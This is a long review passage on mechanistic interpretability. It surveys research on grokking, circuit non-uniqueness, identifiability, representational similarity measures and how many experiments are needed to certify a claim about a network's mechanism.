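Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained networks far beyond the usual stopping point and found that some lost the rule they had learned, which they call anti-grokking. This conflicts with the efficiency account, under which a network should keep the rule as long as the dataset stays large enough. On modular addition, average held-out accuracy rose to 97% and later fell to 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Held-out accuracy for a network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits fell to about 50% after 10 million steps. The abstract's phrase "back to chance" is too strong, since guessing would give about 10% on the digits and around 1% on the sums.

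Unlike ungrokking, the collapse occurred without any reduction in the training data. Varma and colleagues' account assumes weight decay, which the digit network did not have. When Prakash and Martin added a small amount of weight decay, accuracy dropped only slightly, as we would expect if weight decay protects the efficient solution. A similar collapse with weight decay would be a much more serious problem for Varma and colleagues' account.

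Prakash and Martin associate the collapse with a few abnormally large weights. Shuffling the entries of a layer's weight matrix should destroy its structure, but late in training some entries were so large that they still stood out statistically after shuffling. In the digit network, some first-layer weights also looked like individual digits, which suggests it was memorizing particular examples. The large weights can't be the whole explanation, because a few also appeared in the run with weight decay, where accuracy hardly fell.

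The digit network had none of these outliers before it grokked, although its training accuracy was already perfect and its held-out accuracy was poor. Two networks that both fail on held-out data may therefore have memorized their training data in different ways.

### Generalization without the expected circuit

Good held-out accuracy can be misleading too. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. The expected method is to find the bridge between the two facts, Michelle, and then look up her year of birth. They used 40,000 invented facts and a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. They trained the network on every fact individually, but kept 5% of the facts out of the two-step training questions so they could use them for testing.

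With this training, the network learned the training questions after about 100,000 steps, and its performance on the held-out questions stabilized after about a million. The researchers decoded the activity of its middle layers as though it were the final output to see how the network reached its answers, and found that the correct bridge appeared there before the answer.

They then added training questions that used the reserved facts, but only as the second step. The accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the correct bridge could no longer be decoded on the way to the answer. He, Zhang and colleagues call such networks "fake grokked". A failure to decode the bridge doesn't prove that it was absent, so they also taught the networks 2,000 new facts. The fake-grokked networks memorized these facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Networks with the expected circuit could combine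 them when the new fact came first. When it came second, they found the right bridge but still failed to answer.

This is a bigger problem for the efficiency account than the late collapse is. Varma and colleagues divide circuits into those that generalize and those that memorize, and their explanation assumes that every circuit is one or the other. The fake-grokked networks are in between, because they passed one test on unseen questions and failed another. The evidence comes from one architecture and a few mixtures of training data, and Varma and colleagues had expected realistic tasks to involve many kinds of circuit. For tasks like these, a researcher can't rely on a single held-out set to tell a memorized solution from a general one.

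## Does the same thing happen on other tasks and with other training choices?

Networks trained on other small tasks also reach similar accuracy in different ways, but the difference isn't always in the algorithm. Small transformers that count letters or continue a random sequence can use different algorithms. Networks that combine permutations, or that learn modular addition under different learning rules, mostly use the same algorithm but implement it with different circuits. For networks that learned to recognize digits in different orders, the only internal difference researchers have established is in their representations.

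### Counting by comparison or by inventory

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer transformers to replace each letter in a list with the number of times that letter occurs in the list. For example, A, B, D, D, B, B should become 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. In the main experiments, the lists had ten letters from an alphabet of 32. Behrens and colleagues worked out two algorithms for the task and wrote each one directly into a network's weights to prove that it can give perfect accuracy.

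Relation-based counting compares the letters with each other. Attention gives matching pairs of letters more weight than pairs that don't match. If all the embeddings share a component, each match adds a fixed amount of it to a position, and a single neuron can compute the count from the total.

In inventory-based counting, the attention layer mixes all the letters in equal proportions without comparing them, and the next layer has one neuron for each letter of the alphabet. In the example, B makes up half of the mixture. At a position that holds a B, a skip connection adds another full B, so the neuron for B receives 1.5. A built-in offset of −1 leaves 0.5, which is B's count of 3 divided by the length of the list. The neuron for D receives only ⅓, which the offset makes negative, so it outputs zero. This algorithm needs at least 32 neurons.

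The type of attention matters as much as the number of neurons. In standard attention the shares add up to one, so a component common to every letter always arrives in the same amount and carries no information about the count. Such a network therefore needs the inventory. Adding a special symbol at the start of the list solves this problem, because the symbol's share shrinks as the number of matching letters grows. One network with this symbol reached 99.9% accuracy with two neurons in its hidden layer. Without the symbol, a network with 32 neurons reached 99.5%, and one with fixed mixing proportions and 64 neurons reached 100%.

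To check which algorithm these networks had learned, Behrens and colleagues fed artificial mixtures of embeddings directly into the neuron layer. In the two-neuron network, the predicted count depended on the amount of the start symbol in the mixture, regardless of which letters were in it. In the other two networks, it depended mainly on the amount of the letter being counted.

These are different algorithms by almost any standard, but the networks also had different designs, so the difference is less surprising than it would be between two runs of one design. Some designs can support either algorithm when they have enough neurons. Behrens and colleagues couldn't determine which one those networks use, though the structure of the networks' weights suggests a mixture of both.

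### Recognizing a sequence or tallying it

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy studied it in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) using Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. They generated K chains over ten symbols and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from those chains.

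A network can predict the next symbol by memorizing the training chains. It uses the sequence so far to identify which chain produced the sequence, then applies that chain's stored probabilities. Alternatively, it can find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count which symbols followed them, which also works for chains outside the training set.

Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each method. In the tallying circuit, the first attention layer adds a record of the previous symbol to each symbol, and the second selects the positions where this record matches the current symbol. In the memorizing circuit, the second attention layer averages over the whole sequence to produce a summary that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

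Networks memorized when there were few chains and learned to tally when there were many. Near the threshold, at K = 94, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some of the 64 networks formed the tallying circuit early, while others hadn't formed it after 50,000 training steps. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had attributed a similar threshold to how fast the two circuits learn, rather than to a lack of room for memorizing. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the tallying circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by giving the network the chain's identity raised it about tenfold.

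When the number of chains was between this threshold and about 7,000, networks generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of grokking. The likely reason is that memorizing gives a lower training loss here, an advantage it lacks in modular addition. The loss is lower because a network that recognizes a familiar chain can predict well from a shorter sequence than one that tallies.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The general solution is simpler, so training favors it early, but the memorizing solution fits the training data better and replaces it if training continues long enough. They expressed this trade-off as a formula with three adjustable constants and tested it on three other tasks. On one of them, linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in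 the networks' predictions. Networks with wider neuron layers memorized more.

It is less clear whether a network can keep the general solution indefinitely. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that networks learned to solve new regression problems once the training set contained more than about 2,900 tasks, and that longer training gave similar results. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. Gibson and colleagues estimate that networks trained on more than about 7,000 chains never switch back, but they extrapolated this from how the delay lengthens as chains are added. Kinds of diversity other than the number of tasks also matter. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also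 found a transition from a specialized solution to a general one.

Testing a network on new chains distinguishes memorizing from tallying, but it is harder to identify the circuit from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues compared only the networks' outputs with their formulas. Gibson and colleagues showed in a simplified model that, in some designs, the type of circuit used for memorizing can also generalize optimally, so a network whose predictions match a perfect tally may not contain the tallying circuit.

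### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

A permutation is a reordering, such as one of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing one of these shuffles after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle from the 120, and the task, called group multiplication, is to name that single shuffle. Unlike in addition, the order matters. For example, with four cards in the order 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3, but reversing the row before swapping gives 2 3 4 1. Modular addition is a simpler case of the same task, in which every shuffle turns the dial by some number of hours.

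According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, networks represent each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), multiply the matrices for the two inputs, and score each candidate answer c by

logit of c = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which is the case for the correct answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula gives 2 cos wₖ(a+b−c), twice the clock logit. Shuffles have several possible sets of matrices, which correspond to the frequencies in addition. The simplest set assigns +1 to a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. In the main network, this set and one with 4 × 4 matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Across 50 random seeds, most networks learned two sets, typically these, but some learned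 more.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way but came to a different conclusion. They found that the two inputs to most neurons took only a few distinct values. Apart from the simple +1 and −1 case, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices.

Suppose a neuron helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 5 to place 1. This happens if the first shuffle moves the card to some middle place and the second shuffle moves it from there to place 1. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the two shuffles contribute these numbers to the neuron's input:

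| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves a card from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel if the middle places match; otherwise, their sum is positive or negative. A ReLU neuron responds only to a positive sum, so detecting the remaining mismatches requires another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and knowing which of these moves occur is enough to identify the shuffle. The shuffles that move a card from place 5 to place 1 form a coset, like the hours that leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

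If this explanation is right, the networks should work even better with absolute values in place of ReLU, because one neuron could then detect every mismatch. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs had no effect.

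In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the weights in all their networks had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Both patterns can be present because the matrices shuffle a small set of points. The common 4 × 4 matrices shuffle five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each card, and each matrix rearranges the points as its shuffle rearranges the cards. The weight that a neuron gives to a shuffle depends on where the shuffle, or its reverse, sends one of these points. The weight is therefore a combination of matrix entries and is the same for every shuffle in a coset.

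The combined explanation also explains a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Five cards have two sets of 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The favored set needs only five points, while the other needs ten. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the favored set and at least 100 for the other.

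Wu and colleagues tested how complete each explanation was by using it to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, without trying every input. They ran the programs on 100 networks that were all 100% accurate. The program based on the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but gave no guarantee for roughly half. The program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

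Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the predicted circuit. In some, the weights didn't cover all the pairs of points. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the neurons in Yip and colleagues' modular addition network approximate an integral. If so, networks with the same perfect accuracy use different circuits here too. But a failed guarantee doesn't disprove an explanation, because the program may make poor use of it.

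Interventions have the opposite weakness, because an explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong or incomplete. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' tests on a network where they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold, and the results still seemed to support it. The competing explanations here were for networks of the same design, unlike in the dispute over the clock and the pizza. Two published algorithms for a task are therefore not in themselves evidence that networks learn two different algorithms.

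### Changing the learning rule

*Grokking Can Be Steered* changes the relative sizes of neurons' gradients in a network trained on modular addition with p = 31. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. Weight decay outweighs the small gradients, so the neurons that receive them end up with almost no influence on the output. The experiment rescaled the gradient of every neuron in the first hidden layer to the same size without changing its direction.

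If aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(sum of aⱼ)² / (sum of aⱼ²)

The effective number of neurons equals 256 if all 256 neurons have equally large weights, and 128 if half of them do and the rest have none. Equalizing the gradients increased it from about 154 to 254, while held-out accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The networks still used the same algorithm by the paper's definition. With and without equalized gradients, a trigonometric formula fitted to the logits classified every held-out pair correctly.

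The difference had large effects when the researchers deleted neurons or trained the networks on something new.

| Test | About 154 effective neurons | About 254 effective neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
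| Epochs to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The more distributed circuit withstood damage better because it depended less on any one neuron. The concentrated circuit was easier to prune because many of its neurons were nearly unused. These neurons also helped it learn subtraction. When the researchers removed them beforehand, learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652, and this increase accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the circuits. Having already learned addition didn't help the distributed circuit, which learned subtraction no faster than a new network did (1,410 epochs). For multiplication, which doesn't use the same frequencies, a new network needed 1,200 epochs and was faster than either circuit.

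The two-point gap in accuracy could explain some of this, but two other comparisons make that unlikely. In the first, the researchers took one trained network and continued training it with or without equalized gradients. The version with equalized gradients stayed above 98% accuracy on addition but took 1,052 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 608 for the version without. In the second, both networks had 2,048 neurons per layer and were 99.8% accurate. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights, while keeping accuracy at 95%, left 143 neurons in the ordinary network and 1,692 in the equalized one. Equalizing gradients also spread the circuit over more neurons on permutations and on sparse parity, another small task.

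The learning rule can also affect whether a network memorizes its training data or finds a solution that generalizes. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights, fit the training data but still had near-zero accuracy on held-out pairs after 15,000 epochs. Networks trained with the ordinary rule learned to add within that time.

### Changing the order of training

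Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image-recognition networks on handwritten digits. The networks in each pair began with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence, for up to 10,000 updates.

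Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this standard. On average, the two networks in a matched pair still gave different answers on 3.06% of test images, so they computed different functions despite their similar accuracy.

Mutlu compared the networks' internal activity using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two networks arrange a set of inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. The difference score, 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, was 0.139 for the matched pairs. In five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates on the common mixture, so the difference showed no sign of disappearing. The difference also appeared when the two training stages contained the same digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in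 the other. But none of the experiments compared networks that differed only in the order of individual examples, so it is hard to judge how much of the score comes from the order of the tasks.

Two networks can get a score of this size even if they use the same algorithm. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated ReLU neurons whose activity varies equally. If we double one neuron's activity and halve its outgoing weights, every later step and output stays the same, but the layer's CKA with the original falls to 0.86. That difference of 0.14 is about as large as the one Mutlu measured.

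Mutlu also trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal activity to see how easily they could recover the digit. With 500 examples per digit, the classifiers' average accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two training orders. With 50 examples the gap was about 0.6 points, so the information was present in both networks but slightly easier to extract from one. The networks could still use different algorithms, since two algorithms can preserve the same information. They could also use the same algorithm despite their different answers, because slightly different weights can change the answer for an ambiguous digit. We can't tell which is true without knowing the steps each network uses to recognize a digit, and neither CKA nor the classifiers can show us those steps.

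## How can one find out which algorithm a trained network uses?

Neither accuracy nor measures of similarity revealed how Mutlu's networks recognize a digit. To identify an algorithm, researchers need evidence that would look different if the network worked differently. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether two things occur together. The middle rung, intervention, concerns whether changing one of them changes the other. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns whether a particular outcome would have been different if something had been changed. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

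A claim that a network uses a particular algorithm usually needs at least evidence from interventions on the network, because it implies that each step causes the next. Accuracy, logits and recordings of activity provide only associations, but some of them rule out many more candidate algorithms than others.

### From accuracy to interventions

Training accuracy rules out few algorithms. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied scored 100% on its training pairs when it had only memorized them, and it still scored 100% much later, when it could add.

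Held-out accuracy distinguishes these two stages but not two rules that are both right on every input, such as the clock and the pizza. The result also depends on which inputs the researcher holds out, as the fake-grokked networks showed.

Logits contain more information than answers. A network with p = 59 gives 3,481 answers but 205,379 logits, and two algorithms that agree on every answer can produce different logits. From the logits, Zhong and colleagues found that Model A's correct logit depended on a − b and Model B's did not. But different internal steps can produce similar logits. The main network of Yip and colleagues had pizza neurons but clock-like logits, so someone who had only the logits would have picked the wrong algorithm.

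Recordings of internal activity can correct such a mistake because they show what information reaches each part of the network, as with the disc and the torus that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found. But they don't show whether later layers use that information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If the activity in one layer predicts which requests the model will refuse, the refusal is readable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. Something in an earlier layer might cause both the activity and the refusal.

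Researchers can intervene on a network to test whether it uses what they have found in it. For example, Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that encoded the sum. Restricted and excluded loss apply the same idea to the logits.

The conclusion a researcher can draw from an intervention depends on what replaces the original activity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He selected 12 neurons, largely by how much setting them to zero hurt the model's answers. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the margin between the two answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave each selected neuron the value it had on a different capital question, the margin barely changed, because the neurons had nearly the same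 activity on every question. The model needs these neurons to be active, but there is no sign that they carry information about particular capitals, as the zeroing result alone might suggest.

A control with random neurons would not have revealed this error. Swapping in activity from another input is usually the better test because it keeps the neurons within their normal range and changes only what differs between the two inputs. Even then, an explanation can pass for the wrong reason, as the coset explanation did in Wu and colleagues' tests on permutations.

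### Identifiability

Researchers call an explanation identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one candidate. Modular addition with p = 2, its smallest case, shows how this can fail. The four sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose that a network receives the two numbers x and y directly and has four neurons:

| x, y | h₁ = ReLU(x − y) | h₂ = ReLU(y − x) | h₃ = ReLU(x + y) | h₄ = ReLU(x + y − 1) | Output |
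|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄, and the network answers 1 if the output is above ½ and 0 otherwise.

The network still gets all four sums right if we keep only h₁ and h₂, or only h₃ and h₄. These two pairs, which share no neurons, are among the six of 16 possible subsets of neurons that give perfect answers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term strong circuit non-uniqueness for cases like this, in which two circuits reproduce a model's behavior and barely overlap.

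The pair h₃ and h₄ also has more than one interpretation. In one, the network adds the numbers, subtracts 2 if the sum is 2, and answers 1 if anything is left. In the other, h₃ detects that at least one number is 1, h₄ detects that both are, and the network answers 1 if the first is true and the second is not. Interventions don't distinguish the two, because both correctly predict the network's answer every time we replace either neuron's value with its value on another sum.

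This network is an invented example, but Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained ones. According to Yavuz, they used small networks and toy tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for activity that matched it, several algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. They raise the possibility that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control a network. Such an explanation would be enough for some engineering purposes, but it wouldn't show whether two networks use the same algorithm.

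A later study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, trained small networks on logical tasks and found that wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage a network to use few connections made only a small difference. These results count against the hope that larger networks will be easier to explain, though the study tested only small ones.

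In pretrained language models, Yavuz tested questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model answered only the first step. In three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, this made the model favor the intermediate answer, such as Simba, on 28 of 32 questions. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

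Such pairs appeared on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less confident, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. This makes sense because many different small changes can reverse a close decision, so some of the apparent non-uniqueness may come from how easily the answer can be reversed. Yavuz chose the dividing line between more and less confident answers after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

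### Different circuits with the same computation

If one network can contain several valid circuits, finding different circuits in two networks is weak evidence that their algorithms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how weak it is, using five language models from the Pythia family and a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. For each model and condition, they ran an automated circuit search three times, which produced 75 circuits in total. The search removes connections one by one if the model can do without them.

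The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the models copy rare words in a different way. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other frequency bands, its connections generally helped there too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits. The search seems to return one of many interchangeable sets of connections, so small changes in the input can change which set it returns.

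Bayat Makou and colleagues found no difference between rare and common words, but a test that can't detect differences would give the same result. To check their tests, they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. After one cue, the network had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorized answer. In six of these networks, the researchers first confirmed by removing components that the rules depended on different parts. The tests used for rare and common words then found a difference in both the circuits and what they computed. This makes the negative result for those words much more convincing, though the tests could still miss very small differences, or differences inside a component, which the method doesn't examine.

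A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices that researchers make during the analysis and found that the resulting circuits did not function alike. The two studies may have reached different results because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input and kept the method fixed. Either way, comparing lists of connections isn't enough to tell whether two circuits run different algorithms. A researcher who suspects that they do should test each circuit on the inputs that produced the other.

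### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a single circuit or interpretation by comparing families of networks. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so their method samples a few. For two networks, X and Y, it works as follows:

1. Find the components of X that don't matter for the task, such as attention heads that can change without affecting the answers. Alter some of these components to make two variants, X₁ and X₂. Both should still run the same algorithm as X.
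2. Make two variants of Y, called Y₁ and Y₂, in the same way.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their internal activity. Two variants are close if a linear transformation can turn the activity of either one into that of the other with little error.
4. Count a hit if X₁ is at least as close to X₂ as it is to Y₁. Count another if Y₁ is at least as close to Y₂ as it is to X₁.
5. Repeat this n times and calculate the score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity:

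congruity = 1 − |hits/n − 1|

If X and Y use clearly different algorithms, each variant should always be closer to its own relative. Every round then gives two hits, and the congruity is 0. If they use the same algorithm, each comparison should be a coin toss. A round then gives one hit on average, and the congruity is about 1. With 150 hits in 100 rounds, the congruity would be 0.5.

The linear transformation in step 3 prevents some false alarms because a change of coordinates, like the one in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, does not affect the measure.

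Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on their 600 networks, all variants of six hand-written programs, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Four of the algorithms sort the list of ten numbers. One of these then checks that the gaps between neighbors are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. One of the two counting algorithms replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 numbers, so a shared design couldn't explain the results.

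Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. For networks with different algorithms, congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. A sorting network was closer to one with the same algorithm than to one with a different sorting algorithm about 79% of the time, and closer than to one with a counting algorithm more than 99% of the time. The score seems to reflect how many steps two algorithms share, which is useful when people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same, as with the clock and the pizza.

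The calibration may not hold for networks trained in the ordinary way. Sun and Toneva trained the variants to respond to interventions in the same way as the hand-written program, which ordinary training doesn't require. If two ordinary networks use the same algorithm but have different representations, each may still be closest to its own variants, and the score would be wrongly low.

Their next test used ordinary language models, which had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared their activity on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them.

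The high scores within families suggest that the method can detect a common algorithm in ordinary models of very different sizes. If so, researchers could study how Pythia-160M does this task and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B. The low score between families is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

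They also used congruity to compare two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech from a few examples and ordinary prediction of the next word or symbol. The congruity was 0.48 over all predictions. It was higher when the next symbol was a closing bracket or a mark that ends a sentence, and about average for articles and prepositions. This fits the idea that predicting the end of a sentence depends more on grammar. The 0.48 alone is weak evidence about whether the tasks use the same algorithm, since sorting algorithms that differ in their later steps scored 0.43.

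Sun and Toneva prove that similar activity implies similar algorithms only if networks that implement the same algorithm don't vary too much. If we describe an algorithm so loosely that almost any network implements it, the guarantee is useless. A high similarity score also doesn't show which algorithm two networks share, so someone still has to analyze one of them, but perhaps not both.

### What a limited number of experiments can establish

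All these methods test a sample of inputs and interventions, and a sample can mislead by chance. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out what a limited number of experiments can establish about a mechanism, and how many experiments that takes.

In their theory, a claim is a statement that some quantity is above a threshold, for example that a certain set of neurons carries the answer in more than 90% of cases. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert the claim. Whatever the network's true mechanism, the probability of asserting a false claim under this rule must be at most α, which is often 5%.

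Let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ a mechanism that would make the claim false. For each available experiment, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, measures how much evidence one trial gives on average against θ′ when θ is true. It is zero if both mechanisms give the same results with the same probabilities. If wₐ is the share of trials that the researcher devotes to experiment a, then

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of ( sum over a of wₐ · KL(results of a under θ ‖ results of a under θ′) ) ]

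In other words, D* is the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials in the best possible way. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. Otherwise, any certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 5%, the top of the fraction is about 3.

He, Wu and colleagues built two networks for which D* is exactly zero if a researcher can see only inputs and outputs. One is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into each other. It has four units, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each unit computes, with occasional errors, whether an odd number of the other three hold a 1. The input is the first unit's value, and the output is its value two steps later. By then the input has passed through all three other units, and everything else they added has canceled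 out. The second network is a feed-forward chain, which copies the input from one unit to the next with occasional errors. The error rates make the output equal the input about 58% of the time in both networks.

Recording one of the intermediate units distinguishes the algorithms with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four reduces this to about four trials. The outputs match only for this delay of two steps, so measuring the output at another time could also reveal the difference.

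Sometimes recordings are not enough either. In a similar network with five units, suppose that researchers can record only three. These recordings reveal only the product of the two unrecorded units' reliabilities, where 0 means that a unit ignores its inputs and 1 means that it makes no errors. A product of 0.32 could come from 0.4 and 0.8, or from 0.5 and 0.64, and longer recordings would not distinguish these possibilities. An intervention that sets one of the unrecorded units directly would.

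### Circuit size in networks with equal accuracy

He, Wu and colleagues next trained 30 recurrent networks to process a sequence of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Each had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units carried this information, the researchers ran a network on two openings, such as 1 1 0 and 1 0 0. They copied the activity of some units from the second run into the first, then continued with the same ending. The intervention succeeded if the network gave the output it would have given after the second opening.

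They tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of openings and endings. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four. In one network, the circuit size fell from four to three between two points in training, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

These circuits differ, but they may well run the same algorithm. Every network could store "odd" or "even" and switch it at each 1, with some networks storing it across two units and others across three. The number of units that carry a piece of information doesn't show how the network computes it.

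The researchers repeated the experiment with attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same design and training recipe but different random seeds. The task was again to work out who received the drink. Here an intervention succeeded if the model switched to the answer from the second prompt. The table's last column gives the median number of interventions needed to certify that the number of heads in the 90% column is enough.

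| Model | Accuracy | Success with best pair of heads | Success with best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Interventions to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
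| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

The five models that differ only in seed all need two heads at a threshold of 90%, but two of them need a third at 95%. Whether their circuits are the same size therefore depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In each model, the pair found at 90% has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, which suggests that the models may solve the task in much the same way.

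The table also shows how the number of interventions needed depends on D*. The claim that two heads are enough is true of both seeds 81 and 343, and the nearest false alternative is a success rate of exactly 90%. Seed 81's best pair is 7.5 percentage points above that rate, so D* is about 0.043 and the lower bound is about 70 interventions. Seed 343's best pair is only half a point above it, which raises the bound to roughly 20,000. The certificates needed a few times more interventions than these lower bounds. Near the threshold, halving the gap makes the required number of interventions about four times as large.

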